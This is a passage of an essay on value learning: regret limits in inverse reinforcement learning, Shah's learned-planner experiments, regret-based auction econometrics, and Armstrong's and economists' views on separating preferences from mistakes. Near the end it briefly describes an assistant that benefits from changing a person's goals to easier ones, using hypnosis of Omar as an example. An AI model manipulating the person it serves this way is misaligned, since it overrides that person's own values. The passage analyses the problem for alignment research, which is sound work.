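Suppose that under a reward function R the best policy earns 10, the observed policy earns 7 and the worst earns 0. The observed policy has a regret of 10 − 7 = 3. Under −R, the worst policy becomes the best and earns 0, while the observed policy earns −7, so its regret is 7. If the observer sets the regret limit *e* to at least 3 but less than 7, R is kept and −R is ruled out. A limit below 3 rules out both, and a limit of 7 or more keeps both. A mild assumption about the agent's ability can therefore rule out −R, which a preference for simpler explanations could hardly penalise.

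More generally, a limit on regret can keep R and rule out −R only if the agent's regret is smaller under R than under −R. This means that, under R, the agent must do better than the midpoint between the worst policy and the best. Random behaviour often scores near that midpoint, so this is a weak requirement.

A limit on regret can't show whether Omar prefers salad or cake from only two meals. If salad is worth 1 and cake −1, the best pair of meals earns 2 and his earns 0, so his regret is 2. It is also 2 if the values are reversed. But suppose he eats salad at 20 meals a week at home and cake at one meal at the café. If he prefers salad, he earns 19 out of a possible 21, so his regret is 2. If he prefers cake, he earns −19 and his regret is 40, so almost any sensible limit gives the right answer.

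Competence over a whole week is weak evidence about any single choice in it. Because of her false belief about the timetable, Maria takes the bus on 73% of mornings. She earns 7.27 on average, when the tram would earn 8 and the bus 7. Her average loss is therefore 0.73, but it would be only 0.27 if the two values were swapped. Assuming that she loses at most 0.5 per morning on average would rule out her true preference for the tram and keep the opposite one.

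The limit on regret also depends on the scale of the rewards, so the observer has to fix that scale first. In the first example, a limit of 3.5 rules out −R, whose regret is 7. But multiplying −R by 0.4 lowers its regret to 2.8, which is within the limit, even though it still ranks the policies in the opposite order to R. The observer can prevent this by requiring the difference in value between the best and worst policies to be the same, say 10, under every reward function. The limit is then a share of that difference, of which the agent loses 30% if R is right and 70% if −R is right.

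### What the limit leaves in

The rewards from two of the degenerate pairs pass every limit, even *e* = 0. If the reward is always zero, no policy loses anything. If the reward is 1 for whatever the agent did and 0 for anything else, the observed policy is already optimal. Fixing the scale of the rewards excludes the zero reward, which makes the best and worst policies equally good, but this exclusion is the observer's assumption and isn't based on the agent's behaviour. It also doesn't exclude the second reward, which can be rescaled to fit.

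The true reward R can also be blended with this one in any proportion. A blend gives weight λ to R and weight 1 − λ to the reward for whatever was done. The observed policy loses at most 3λ on the first part and nothing on the second, so if R passes the limit, every blend does too. For Omar, the blends differ in how much of the café cake counts as a lapse and how much as a treat. From his competence we can infer that he generally prefers salad, but not which blend is right.

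Tightening the limit doesn't help. At *e* = 2, R itself is ruled out, and under every reward function that remains, the agent's losses are smaller than they really are.

The podcast host Daniel Filan discussed a similar case with Rohin Shah, who has worked on learning human biases from data. Filan argued that somebody who wears a seat belt cares about staying alive, and that eating a bit of cake is not strong evidence to the contrary. Shah replied that an observer who assumes perfect optimality would draw the odder conclusion that people don't want to die in violent accidents but don't mind dying from the effects of eating cake. An observer can always add such distinctions to make behaviour look deliberate. Filan also thought that eating cake is sometimes a good idea, and a limit on regret is compatible with that view too.

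### Learning the planner from examples

An observer might assume competence only to settle the sign of the reward, and learn everything else about how the agent plans from data. Shah and colleagues tried this with a neural network that learns how the demonstrator plans. They wanted a method that would work without a complete list of human biases, since nobody has one.

Rohin Shah and his colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, in order to exclude planners that are just a separate list of habits for each task. Shah told Filan that he couldn't give this assumption a formal meaning, because a single planner can always contain a separate instruction for every environment. In practice, they use one neural network for all the tasks and rely on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. This tendency doesn't rule out the flipped planner, which is about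 as simple as the original, so they tried two additions, which lead to two algorithms.

One further assumption is that the observer knows the demonstrator's rewards in some tasks. The algorithm trains the network on those tasks until it reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour from the known rewards. It then freezes the network and looks for the rewards that best explain the behaviour in the other tasks. Filan suggested that experimenters could create tasks with known rewards by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so they should be worth exactly twice as much to a person as one, whereas doubling a sum of money doesn't generally double its value to them.

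The other addition is to assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal. This algorithm has three steps:

1. It simulates a flawless agent in random tasks and trains the network to imitate it.
2. It freezes the network and finds rewards that roughly explain the real demonstrator's behaviour.
3. It adjusts the network and the rewards together until they fit the behaviour better.

This procedure uses near-optimality only to choose where training starts, and sets no limit *e*. The hope is that training will stop at a nearby planner and not reach a flipped one. Filan pointed out that the strength of the assumption then depends on how long training lasts and how large its steps are. Rohin Shah agreed that a penalty for moving away from the flawless planner would be easier to control, and said he had simply tried the first approach that occurred to him.

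Both algorithms use a value iteration network. Value iteration is a standard planning method that repeatedly updates the value of each square on a map from its reward and the values of its neighbours. The network does ten rounds of these updates with adjustable weights, so training can turn it into a planner that overrates its chances or neglects distant rewards. Training can also hold the weights fixed and adjust the rewards instead. Rohin Shah thought the network probably didn't look far enough ahead to represent perfect planning exactly, so even its "optimal" starting point was an approximation.

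### How well the learned planners did

The tests used random 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a positive or negative reward. Each test had 8,000 demonstrations. The algorithm with known rewards received the rewards for 7,000 of them and had to infer the rest.

Shah and colleagues simulated six kinds of demonstrator: a flawless one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted one, and two that overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would succeed. They also simulated each with Boltzmann noise. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate either flawless or Boltzmann agents, then kept it fixed to represent an observer who assumes one of these models. They scored each inferred reward by planning flawlessly with it and measuring the true reward earned, as a percentage of the maximum.

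The table shows their average results for the demonstrators without noise, those with noise, and all twelve. The last column shows how often each method predicted the demonstrator's next action after the walls moved but the rewards stayed the same.

| Method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network fixed, assumes no mistakes | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% | 58.8% |
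| Network fixed, assumes Boltzmann choice | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% | 59.4% |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 60.0% |
| Near-optimal start, network and rewards adjusted together | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% | 61.2% |
| Near-optimal start, network and rewards adjusted in turn | 84.2% | 85.8% | 85.0% | 60.7% |
| No near-optimal start, adjusted together | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 69.1% |
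| No near-optimal start, adjusted in turn | −3.6% | −4.2% | −3.9% | 61.0% |
| Exact planning calculation instead of a network | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% | 24.1% |

Shah and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about which version is their near-optimality algorithm. Their description matches the version that adjusts everything together, which scored 88.5% for the flawless demonstrator. But in the text they report 86.2%, which is the score of the version that takes turns in the full results. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

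On average, learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions. But for demonstrators without noise, assuming no mistakes worked as well as either learned planner, even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. For noisy demonstrators, assuming Boltzmann choice worked about as well as learning the planner from a near-optimal start. Most of the benefit therefore came from not having to know in advance whether the demonstrator was noisy, rather than from learning systematic biases.

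The two noisy hyperbolic discounters are the exception. With known rewards, the algorithm scored about 99% for both, compared with 76% and 77% from the near-optimal start. On the other ten demonstrators, the near-optimal start did slightly better, at 88.4% to 87.7%, so these two account for the whole advantage of known rewards. Rohin Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more. The paper's explanation is that most of the simulated demonstrators were close to optimal, and only the algorithm with the near-optimal start made use of this.

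Replacing the network with an exact calculation raised the score for a flawless demonstrator from about 87% to 98.1%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a network is much larger than the gain from learning the biases, and they recommend a middle course between pure learning and the use of known human biases. Their results support the conclusion about the loss for demonstrators without noise, where the exact calculation beat every network despite having the wrong model of the biases. For noisy demonstrators, it did far worse than the learned planners. The results include no exact calculation designed for noisy demonstrators, so they don't show how much of that failure is due to the noise and how much to the biases.

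These scores are also a lenient test of the inferred rewards. Rohin Shah explained that a planner does well in such grids if it knows which square has the highest reward, and that the other squares matter much less. A demonstrator who reaches the best square reveals which one it is, even by a clumsy route. A score of 89.5% therefore doesn't mean that the inferred reward function was nearly right, and a task with many competing aims would be harder.

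### Accurate predictions from useless rewards

Without the near-optimal start, planning with the inferred rewards earned about as much as planning with random rewards, which is close to zero because the good and bad squares roughly balance. This is the practical effect of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that every reward function fits every policy.

Yet the version that adjusted everything together without that start predicted behaviour better than any other method, for all twelve demonstrators. It was right 69.1% of the time on average, and its rewards earned 2.6% of the maximum. The exact calculation was right only 24.1% of the time, when guessing among the five possible moves would give 20%, but for the flawless demonstrator its rewards earned 98.1%. (Several moves are often equally good, which makes high accuracy difficult for every method.)

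When a planner network and a reward table are trained together, only their combination has to fit the behaviour. The table can therefore encode the demonstrator's goal in any way the planner learns to decode, for example by giving attractive squares low numbers. The pair still predicts behaviour well in new mazes. The rewards become useless only with a different planner that treats high numbers as good.

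An engineer who chose the method that best predicted behaviour in new mazes would therefore pick one of the two that learned nothing about what the demonstrator wanted. Starting from a flawless planner prevents this because it fixes the meaning of the numbers before the network sees any real behaviour.

Rohin Shah has since become more doubtful about the project. He told Filan that he mostly agreed with an argument for the Boltzmann model, since an observer mainly needs a model that gives every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one. He still expected the Boltzmann model to misread systematic mistakes as preferences.

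### Agents that are still learning

All these demonstrators have a fixed level of skill, but people often start badly and improve. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of someone who tries many genres of film before finding out that they like thrillers. An observer of such a learner can assume competence in the long run and allow for early mistakes.

The no-regret learner is the weaker of the paper's two models. Its total regret over T decisions stays within a limit f(T) that grows more slowly than T. For example, if f(T) is 2√T and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total regret after 10,000 decisions is at most 200, or an average of 0.02 per decision.

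If the learner faces the same choice every time, the observer can simply assign a reward of 1 to whatever the learner did last time and 0 to everything else. Anyone who acted on this prediction would repeat the learner's choices one step late, so their total loss would be at most 1 + f(T). The extra 1 covers the first decision, when there is nothing to copy. If there are several situations, the rule requires one blind guess in each.

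This is a real guarantee, but the predicted reward is one that rewards whatever the learner did. Such a reward satisfies any limit on regret, and acting on it only imitates the learner.

The paper's proof that the rest of the reward function stays hidden uses a learner who always takes the first of two actions. This behaviour is optimal if the rewards are 1 and 0, but also if both are ½, so an observer can't tell whether the learner strongly prefers the first action or is indifferent. Whatever rewards the observer predicts, the average error under one of these two reward functions is at least 0.35 per decision, measured as the straight-line distance between the predicted and true rewards. More data won't lower this minimum.

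The assumption is also stronger than it sounds in tasks with several situations, because the paper compares the learner with someone who follows the best policy from the start. A student who chooses the wrong degree and can never switch keeps doing worse than that person, so the student doesn't count as a no-regret learner, however wisely they act afterwards.

The second model assumes more. At each step, the learner follows the Boltzmann formula with their current estimate of the rewards. The estimate may be wrong, but its total error over T decisions must grow more slowly than T. The observer counts how often the learner has taken each action and works backwards through the formula:

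R(a) = (1/β) · (log of the frequency of a − average log frequency of all actions)

This fixes the average reward at zero, since the behaviour can't reveal it.

Suppose Maria underrates the tram by 2 for her first 100 mornings, then learns the true timetable and judges correctly. With β = 1, she takes the tram on 27% of mornings at first and on 73% later. After 200 mornings, the two phases cancel and the observer estimates the tram's advantage at 0. The estimate is typically about 0.78 after 1,000 mornings and 0.98 after 10,000, close to the true value of 1. If she had never learned, the estimate would have stayed at −1.

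The paper proves that the estimate improves in this way in general, but the bound on its error is divided by the probability of the rarest action. If the tram were better by 10, Maria would take the bus about 4.5 times in 100,000, and the bound would be roughly 22,000 times looser than it would be without the division. The bound also applies only if the learner has tried every action and the observer knows β. The paper leaves open whether another method could match the learner's eventual choice probabilities with a guarantee that avoids this division.

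The paper also concedes that the Boltzmann model does not capture human cognitive limits, because a learner in this model has to end up with perfect estimates. Omar would have to learn exactly how much harm cake does him. He gets the pleasure at once, but any harm may take decades to appear, and he may never connect it with the cake.

### Bidders with one unknown value

Economists have used the no-regret assumption with more success in online advertising auctions. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) use an advertiser's bids to infer how much a click is worth to that advertiser. Earlier methods assumed that all bidders were in equilibrium, where nobody could gain by changing their bid. Nekipelov and colleagues assume only that, over time, a bidder does nearly as well as they would have done with the best fixed bid.

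The analyst usually doesn't know how small the bidder's regret is. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) therefore treats both the value and the regret as unknown, and asks which pairs fit the bids. Each alternative bid rules out some pairs. Suppose a higher fixed bid would have brought an advertiser 0.1 more clicks per auction and cost 0.3 more, while a lower one would have lost 0.1 clicks and saved 0.5. If a click is worth *v*, the regret *r* must satisfy

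r ≥ 0.1v − 0.3 and r ≥ 0.5 − 0.1v

The smallest regret is 0.1, at *v* = 4, so the bidder's behaviour is not optimal for any value of *v*. If the analyst allows a regret of 0.2, *v* can be anything from 3 to 5.

Here a limit on regret gives a useful answer because the analyst already knows almost the whole reward function. Advertisers want clicks and don't want to pay for them, so the analyst only has to infer how much a click is worth to them. These assumptions also rule out the possibility that advertisers just want to make exactly the bids they made.

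Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to Microsoft's auction data and estimated that advertisers typically bid less than a click was worth to them, commonly by as much as 40%. Regret was almost zero for some advertisements but substantial for most, perhaps because the advertisers were still learning. Nobody knew the advertisers' true values, so the study couldn't show whether the estimates were right.

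Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, could compare their estimates with the players' true values because they had assigned those values themselves. In their experiment, 120 people played in groups of five, with one auction every second for 25 minutes. Each player received a random value of 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins per click. The researchers then estimated each player's value as the one that minimised the player's regret over the second half of the game.

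These estimates were at least as accurate as those from the equilibrium methods, although the no-regret assumption is much weaker. The players never settled into an equilibrium, and they changed their bids more and more often as the game went on.

However, competence varied widely among players. Those with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while those with the lowest value lost more than 50%. The correlation between value and regret was −0.68. Low-value players bid too much, apparently because they found it frustrating to lose most auctions, as they would have if they had bid sensibly. All the methods made large errors in inferring these players' values.

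This makes it hard to set a single limit on regret. Nisan and Noti assigned the values at random, so the difference can't be due to the players' education or intelligence. How well players pursued their goal depended on the value the observer was trying to infer. Under one of the two payment rules, the best strategy was always to bid one's true value, so an overbidding player with a low value looked just like a sensible player with a higher one.

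### Several imperfect people

We can also learn more from a limit on regret by applying it to several people who share the same values but make different mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies an observer who sees one flawless expert and several weaker ones, such as a professional racing driver and some amateurs. The observer knows a limit on each weaker expert's regret.

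The flawless expert shows which action is best but not by how much. The weaker experts put an upper limit on the difference, because a mistake that a competent person makes often can't be very large. Maria takes the bus on 73% of mornings, so a limit of 1 per morning on her losses caps the tram's advantage at 1.4. If she took the bus on only 10% of mornings, the same limit would allow an advantage of 10. A weaker expert adds nothing if they behave exactly like the flawless one or if their limit is very loose. Poiani and colleagues also prove that the observer may need many more demonstrations to use the weaker experts, especially if those experts act unpredictably.

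*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* does not require a flawless expert. One of its theorems applies when the demonstrators together behave almost optimally. Suppose some mixture of their behaviour differs from the best policy by 0.05 in how often it takes each action in each state, and their average limit is 0.02. Then the best policy loses at most 0.07 under any reward function that satisfies all the limits.

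Another theorem covers demonstrators who are all poor but together show enough to infer the reward. The paper tests this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, each of which moves the agent from one square to another. Each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the rest. The policy that was optimal under the inferred reward had a loss of 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. The loss for a maximum-entropy method barely fell, from 0.564 to 0.550.

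The results were similar for a language model that learned to call five arithmetic tools from five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one. The inferred reward ranked a fully correct answer above a slightly wrong one 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%, below the 50% expected by chance. With all five demonstrators, four get any given tool wrong, so a method that fits the pooled data tends to reward the mistake. The other method treats each demonstrator's limit as a separate condition, so the four who get a tool wrong don't outweigh the one who gets it right.

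The demonstrators in both tests had different gaps in their knowledge, which helped the inference. If all 20 had ignored the same portal, comparing them would not have shown that it was useful.

A reward that is the same everywhere still satisfies every limit. To avoid choosing it, the method picks the reward function that most clearly separates the demonstrators from some baseline, such as random behaviour or the language model before fine-tuning. This adds a second assumption about competence, that the demonstrators are much better than the baseline.

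The method also needs a way to set the limits. If nobody knows them, the paper suggests starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate test data. But checking whether an inferred reward leads to good results requires a measure of what the demonstrators want, which their behaviour alone can't provide. Without that measure, tightening the limits only favours reward functions that make the demonstrators look more competent.

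## Where can the assumptions that behaviour does not supply come from?

Some beliefs about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, cannot be deduced from observations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs "normative assumptions". Two examples are that the agent acts near-optimally and that its rewards are known. An experimenter who programs a simulated demonstrator knows whether such assumptions are true, but an assistant that serves a real person has to get them from another source, such as the person's brain, other people's judgement, a rule about which choices to trust, or the person's own considered opinion.

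### Looking inside the agent

The impossibility results concern behaviour alone, so an observer who can also see how the agent produces its behaviour may be able to avoid them. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker from Armstrong's earlier *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*. The player, again called Alice, holds two kings. The shared cards are a king, a queen, two tens and a seven, so she has a full house. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only with the other two tens, one of the 990 pairs he could hold, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding.

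She may want the money and have worked out the odds. Or she may want Bob, hope a big win will put him in a good mood, and infer from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites for this hand, so her call is a real-life example of the sign flip.

Now suppose the observer can read the program that Alice runs. In *Figuring out what Alice wants part II*, it estimates her chance of winning as

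P(win) = a · h₁(her cards, shared cards) + (1 − a) · h₂(Bob's behaviour)

where *a* is the weight she gives to the cards. Say h₁ is 0.999 and h₂ is 0.1. An Alice who wants to win calls when P(win) is above 0.5. With *a* = 0.9, P(win) is 0.91 and she calls. An Alice who wants to lose calls when P(win) is below 0.5. With *a* = 0.2, P(win) is 0.28 and she calls too. Her move is the same, but the direction of the inequality in the code is different.

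In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong agrees that watching Alice in other situations, such as when she glimpses Bob's cards or confides in a friend, would in practice show whether she wants Bob or money. But he argues that this works only because we already assume a great deal about how people act on what they want. A being that wanted Bob could in principle act in every situation exactly like one that wanted money, though it would be unlike any human we know.

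Reading the program is also difficult because a brain doesn't come with labels such as "P(win)". The meaning of h₁ is fairly clear, since it rises with the quality of Alice's hand. For h₂, we can see only that it changes with how confident Bob looks. If Alice thinks Bob is a bluffer, his confidence suggests that his hand is weak. A program that relies on h₂ and folds when Bob looks confident would then give up hands that Alice expects to win.

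Armstrong proposes checking how each part fits with everything else. If h₂ changes in the right direction whenever Bob reveals his cards, and also rises when Alice's own cards are better, it is hard to interpret as anything but an estimate of her chances. In his harder example, the word game Codenames, Bob gives the clue "aquatic" and means "dolphin". Alice's model of his associations puts "New York" closest because it is on the coast, and every new clue makes the model worse. She could be trying to win with a terrible model of Bob, or losing on purpose. Armstrong would say she is trying to win if the faulty part belongs to a larger model that she uses whenever she sees Bob or thinks about him. He believes that a sufficiently detailed mind has only a few sensible interpretations. That is a big improvement on a theorem that allows every reward function, but he supports this claim about minds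 only with toy programs.

Some desires may never affect behaviour. Suppose Omar longs to leave his job, but a mental filter blocks every action or remark that would serve this wish. His complete policy is then the same as that of a man who is content with his job, and only examining his brain could reveal the difference. Even then, an assistant wouldn't know whether to help him leave, because one person might say that the filter is suppressing what Omar really wants, and another that a wish that never influences what he says or does isn't one of his goals.

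### How people judge each other

People can tell what others want without brain scans. They mostly agree on when somebody is angry, and they agree that drink impairs judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people can't have learned to separate wants from mistakes just by watching one another. They conclude that people share priors, beyond a preference for simplicity, that don't come from observation.

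The argument shows that observers share some prior, but not that the prior is correct, since observers with the same built-in misconception would agree just as well. We have some reason to trust the prior, because people probably understand others partly by imagining themselves in the same position, and human minds are alike in many ways. This reason is weakest when the other person is unusual.

People also agree less than this suggests, as the studies of cultural differences and of the Allais paradox showed. Joan Miller, who compared Americans and Indians in 1984, attributed the differences to cultural ideas of what a person is, not to the participants' knowledge or reasoning ability. A designer who relies on shared judgement therefore has to decide whose judgement to use when people differ. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people tend to overlook their own biases, and that psychologists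 discovered many biases only recently, so people can miss an error even when they all agree.

Armstrong is still fairly hopeful, and calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". He suggests that a system could extract the assumptions people already use to interpret each other, instead of deriving them from first principles. Learning how people infer values would help with everyone, whereas learning one person's values tells you only about that person.

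In the discussion of Armstrong's post, a critic objected that the method people use to infer each other's values is as hard to identify as the values themselves. People's judgements of each other are also behaviour, and they also contain mistakes. If Maria's neighbour says Maria takes the bus because she likes it, the neighbour may not know that Maria is wrong about the tram. The system would need to work out what the neighbour would say with better information, which requires a model of the neighbour's errors. Armstrong accepted that extracting people's assumptions is no easier than extracting their preferences, but he didn't think either task was hopeless.

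### Building a utility function from partial preferences

Armstrong later proposed finding people's values in the mental models they form of particular situations. When Omar pictures tomorrow's lunch and thinks of the salad as the better option, the picture and the label "better" together form what Armstrong calls a partial preference. A partial preference compares situations that differ in one respect and leaves out the rest. Two people with the same policy can have different partial preferences, so the theorem doesn't apply. The normative assumption is that a person's preferences are made up of these labels, and Armstrong acknowledges that this is a choice.

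A system would first collect the partial preferences, partly by asking hypothetical questions. These have to be short because a long conversation could create new preferences. The system would weight each preference by its strength, with less weight for bizarre situations. It would then extend the preferences to cases the person has never considered and add them up. Preferences about preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, would then raise or lower the weights of the others.

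Suppose Omar's pleasure in cake has a weight of 5, and his concern for his health, which favours salad, has a weight of 4. The total favours cake by 1. But he would also like to be less easily tempted. If that wish cuts the weight of the pleasure by 40%, to 3, the total favours salad by 1. The result depends on how much one preference is allowed to reduce the weight of another, and Omar may have no opinion about that. Armstrong admits that the procedure contains many choices of this kind, and hopes that any reasonable set of them would avoid disasters. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences.

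The proposal has met several objections. One reader valued positive conscious experiences but didn't know how to extend this preference to every possible physical system, since nobody can tell which systems are conscious. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning can't yet do this. The critic of his earlier post worried that a system that borrowed a person's mental models would inherit any errors in them, such as false beliefs about engineering. The critic added that Omar's model of Maria contains her likes and dislikes, which the system mustn't mistake for his. The critic also predicted that most neuroscientists would say the necessary measurements are impossible now and will still be impossible in ten years.

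Armstrong answered the worry about inherited errors with the example of a person whose preference is "if someone is drowning, I should help them". A system that understands what the words refer to can save the drowning swimmer by a method that person has never imagined. He conceded that the neuroscience is closer to science fiction for now. The critic still said they were more optimistic about this than about any other existing approach to learning values.

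### Which choices should economists trust?

Economists who advise governments have to use the evidence available today to judge what is good for people. They have traditionally assumed that people choose what is best for themselves. Behavioural welfare economists try to do without that assumption, so they face the same problem as an IRL observer.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid claims about hidden objectives. They say a person unambiguously chooses *x* over *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, and they leave the comparison open where choices conflict. They prove that, under weak assumptions, these rankings never form a cycle, and that no other criterion can settle more comparisons without sometimes overruling what people choose.

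Whether Omar's choices conflict depends on how the analyst describes them. Bernheim and Rangel separate the options from "ancillary conditions", such as the default option or the time of the decision, which can influence a choice but shouldn't affect how we evaluate it. They suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else made the choice. A car's colour would, so it belongs to the option. Whether the cakes are in view changes if Omar's doctor orders his lunch by telephone, so it is an ancillary condition. Described this way, his choices conflict, and the theory doesn't rank salad against cake. But if the café bakes better cakes than he can get at home, his options differ between the two places and his choices don't conflict. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that analysts may draw the line between options and ancillary conditions differently. This line serves much the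 same purpose as the division between planner and reward function.

Bernheim and Rangel settle more cases by discarding choices that a person made while misperceiving the options. Evidence of misperception can come from neuroscience, or simply from a test of what the person knew. For example, American visitors to Britain often look left and step into the road, although they know the traffic comes from the right, and nobody infers from this that they want to be run over. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice made in suspect conditions that contradicts the person's choices in other conditions.

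The rule works fairly well for Maria. A quiz would show that she has the tram's record wrong, so her choices before the city installed the screen don't count. But she still takes the bus on 27% of mornings afterwards, so the rule can't treat it as something she never chooses. The rule helps less with Omar, who knows exactly what is on the plate. Some economists trust decisions made in advance, because temptation is absent, while others trust decisions made on the spot, because they think a person fully appreciates the pleasure only then. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices can't settle which decisions to trust. They are also wary of discarding whichever choice is rarer, because there are many ways to count choices, and people may see most clearly in a rare situation.

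Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, want to find the hidden preferences. They first argue that choices alone would not be enough to identify them even if people were perfectly rational. Someone who always shares when she has the chance may enjoy giving, or she may give out of guilt and wish the chance had never come up. She makes the same choice in both cases once she has the chance.

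They then show how to infer both a mistake and a preference. After seeing a coin land heads three times, a woman prefers a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, although with a fair coin the second is worth $2.50 more on average. After three tails she makes the opposite error, and with no previous flips she makes no error. If she wants to maximise her expected winnings, she must think that tails has more than a 54% chance after three heads. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of one result the other is "due".

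Next she bets for fruit. After three heads, she prefers a bet that gives her four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that gives her five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. With a fair coin, the second bet gives her more of both fruits on average. But she expects tails, so to her the choice is mostly between four oranges and five apples. We can infer that she likes oranges more, even though her choice gets her fewer of them on average. If she gives tails a 70% chance and values fruit in proportion to the amount, an orange must be worth at least about 1.8 apples to her. If she gives tails a 60% chance, it must be worth at least 3.5.

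All of these choices would also be rational if she enjoyed betting on tails after heads. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge this but prefer the fallacy as an explanation because it predicts her choices in new situations. The method must also assume that a dollar is worth the same to her whichever way the coin lands, much as other methods start from tasks with known rewards.

Kőszegi and Rabin cite a real case in which the analyst needs a further assumption. Louis Giordano and colleagues asked long-term heroin addicts to put a price on a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those whose craving had just been satisfied offered significantly less than those in withdrawal, although both groups faced the same future situation. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that satisfied addicts underestimate their future cravings, but the prices alone would also fit the view that addicts in withdrawal overestimate theirs.

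Bernheim and Rangel would discard the bets the woman makes after a run of heads, and would have to offer her a plain choice of fruit to learn which she prefers. Kőszegi and Rabin infer her preference from those bets. Bernheim and Rangel accept that an analyst who understood the person's thinking well enough could reinterpret a mistaken choice in this way, but they suspect that in most cases no such understanding exists. Bernheim also sees serious conceptual difficulties in attempts to infer well-being from choices. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Kőszegi and Rabin count an action as a mistake if the person wouldn't take it when able to fully assess the consequences. This definition covers errors that a person makes every time, while Bernheim and Rangel's needs at least one better choice for comparison.

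Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, favour explicit models of how people with limited rationality choose, while acknowledging that these models bring problems too. For example, suppose a diner always orders soup and never turns to the second page of the menu, where the curry is. On Bernheim and Rangel's definition, he unambiguously chooses soup over curry, unless somebody finds out about the second page and discards his orders. Under a model of limited attention, his orders would not count as evidence about curry in the first place. But if he has instead read the whole menu and dislikes curry, using the model means discarding good evidence.

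Bouacida and Martin (2019) tested how much is lost without a model. They applied two cautious model-free methods to standard data from laboratories and everyday purchases, and found little ambiguity about what most individuals should get. This eases the worry that cautious methods would rarely give an answer, but it doesn't show that the answers are right, because a person who makes the same mistake every time also produces unambiguous choices.

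A deeper objection is that there may be no consistent preferences beneath the mistakes. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) criticises economists who try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Christiano has a similar doubt about modelling people as rational agents with errors added. Many economists have continued anyway. Rees-Jones (2024) reports in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* that researchers increasingly model people's welfare together with the forces that lead them to unwise decisions. Those forces can include preferences that somebody has judged irrelevant to welfare, and that judgement is an explicit normative assumption.

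### Asking what the person would conclude

An assistant could also stop looking for hidden values and aim for whatever Omar would conclude if he learned the relevant facts and thought them over, with as much help as he needed. In principle, Christiano's lookup table already contains that conclusion, because it includes what Omar would write after a month of reading about diet, so no one has to divide his policy into a planner and a reward function. Some philosophers similarly define welfare as the satisfaction of the preferences a person would have if well informed, a view that *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* supports.

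There is some evidence that people can recognise their own mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked participants which axioms (rules of consistent choice) they wanted their decisions to satisfy, and gave them incentives to answer carefully. Participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choice that broke a rule they had endorsed. Many wanted to follow the standard axioms and changed their choices to fit. This let participants, rather than the experimenters, decide what counted as an error. But rules of consistency don't determine most of a person's values, since Omar could satisfy them by always choosing salad or by always choosing cake.

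Deliberation also needs assumptions about what counts as good thinking. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with participants about the Allais paradox, some changed their minds. They may have understood the problem better, or they may have given in to an expert. Omar might decide on salad after a month with a nutritionist and on cake after a month with a food writer. The designer of the process has to choose Omar's teachers, their order and when he should stop, and has to assume that he reports his conclusion honestly.

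Bernheim and Rangel raise a related problem with asking people which of their choices to respect. Omar's answer would be one more choice, made at a distance from the cake, and it can't show whether that distance improves his judgement or makes him forget how good cake is. Asking him which answer to trust only produces another answer, and this could go on for ever. Armstrong worries instead about where a habit of discarding preferences might lead, so he would keep even those that a person's higher-order wishes overrule, with a very low weight.

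Nobody could deliberate for a month over every decision, so in practice a system would have to predict the result from shorter deliberations. Even so, the designers don't need a complete theory of human error, because they only need Omar to think well in one setting that they can prepare carefully.

### When changing the person scores best

We use all these sources to work out what a person wants, but an assistant that acts on the answer can also change the person. The assistant described earlier, which had a 3% doubt about somebody's values, gained by giving that person an easier goal. If we call this manipulation, we have already made an assumption about the person's values.

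Suppose Omar, left alone, eats salad at all 20 of his meals at home, and an assistant could hypnotise him into eating cake at all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis gives three explanations that fit what he does in both conditions:

- He always plans well, and hypnosis changes what he wants from salad to cake.
- Hypnosis takes over his planning, but happens to make him do what he now wants.
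- He wants salad throughout, and hypnosis forces him to eat cake.

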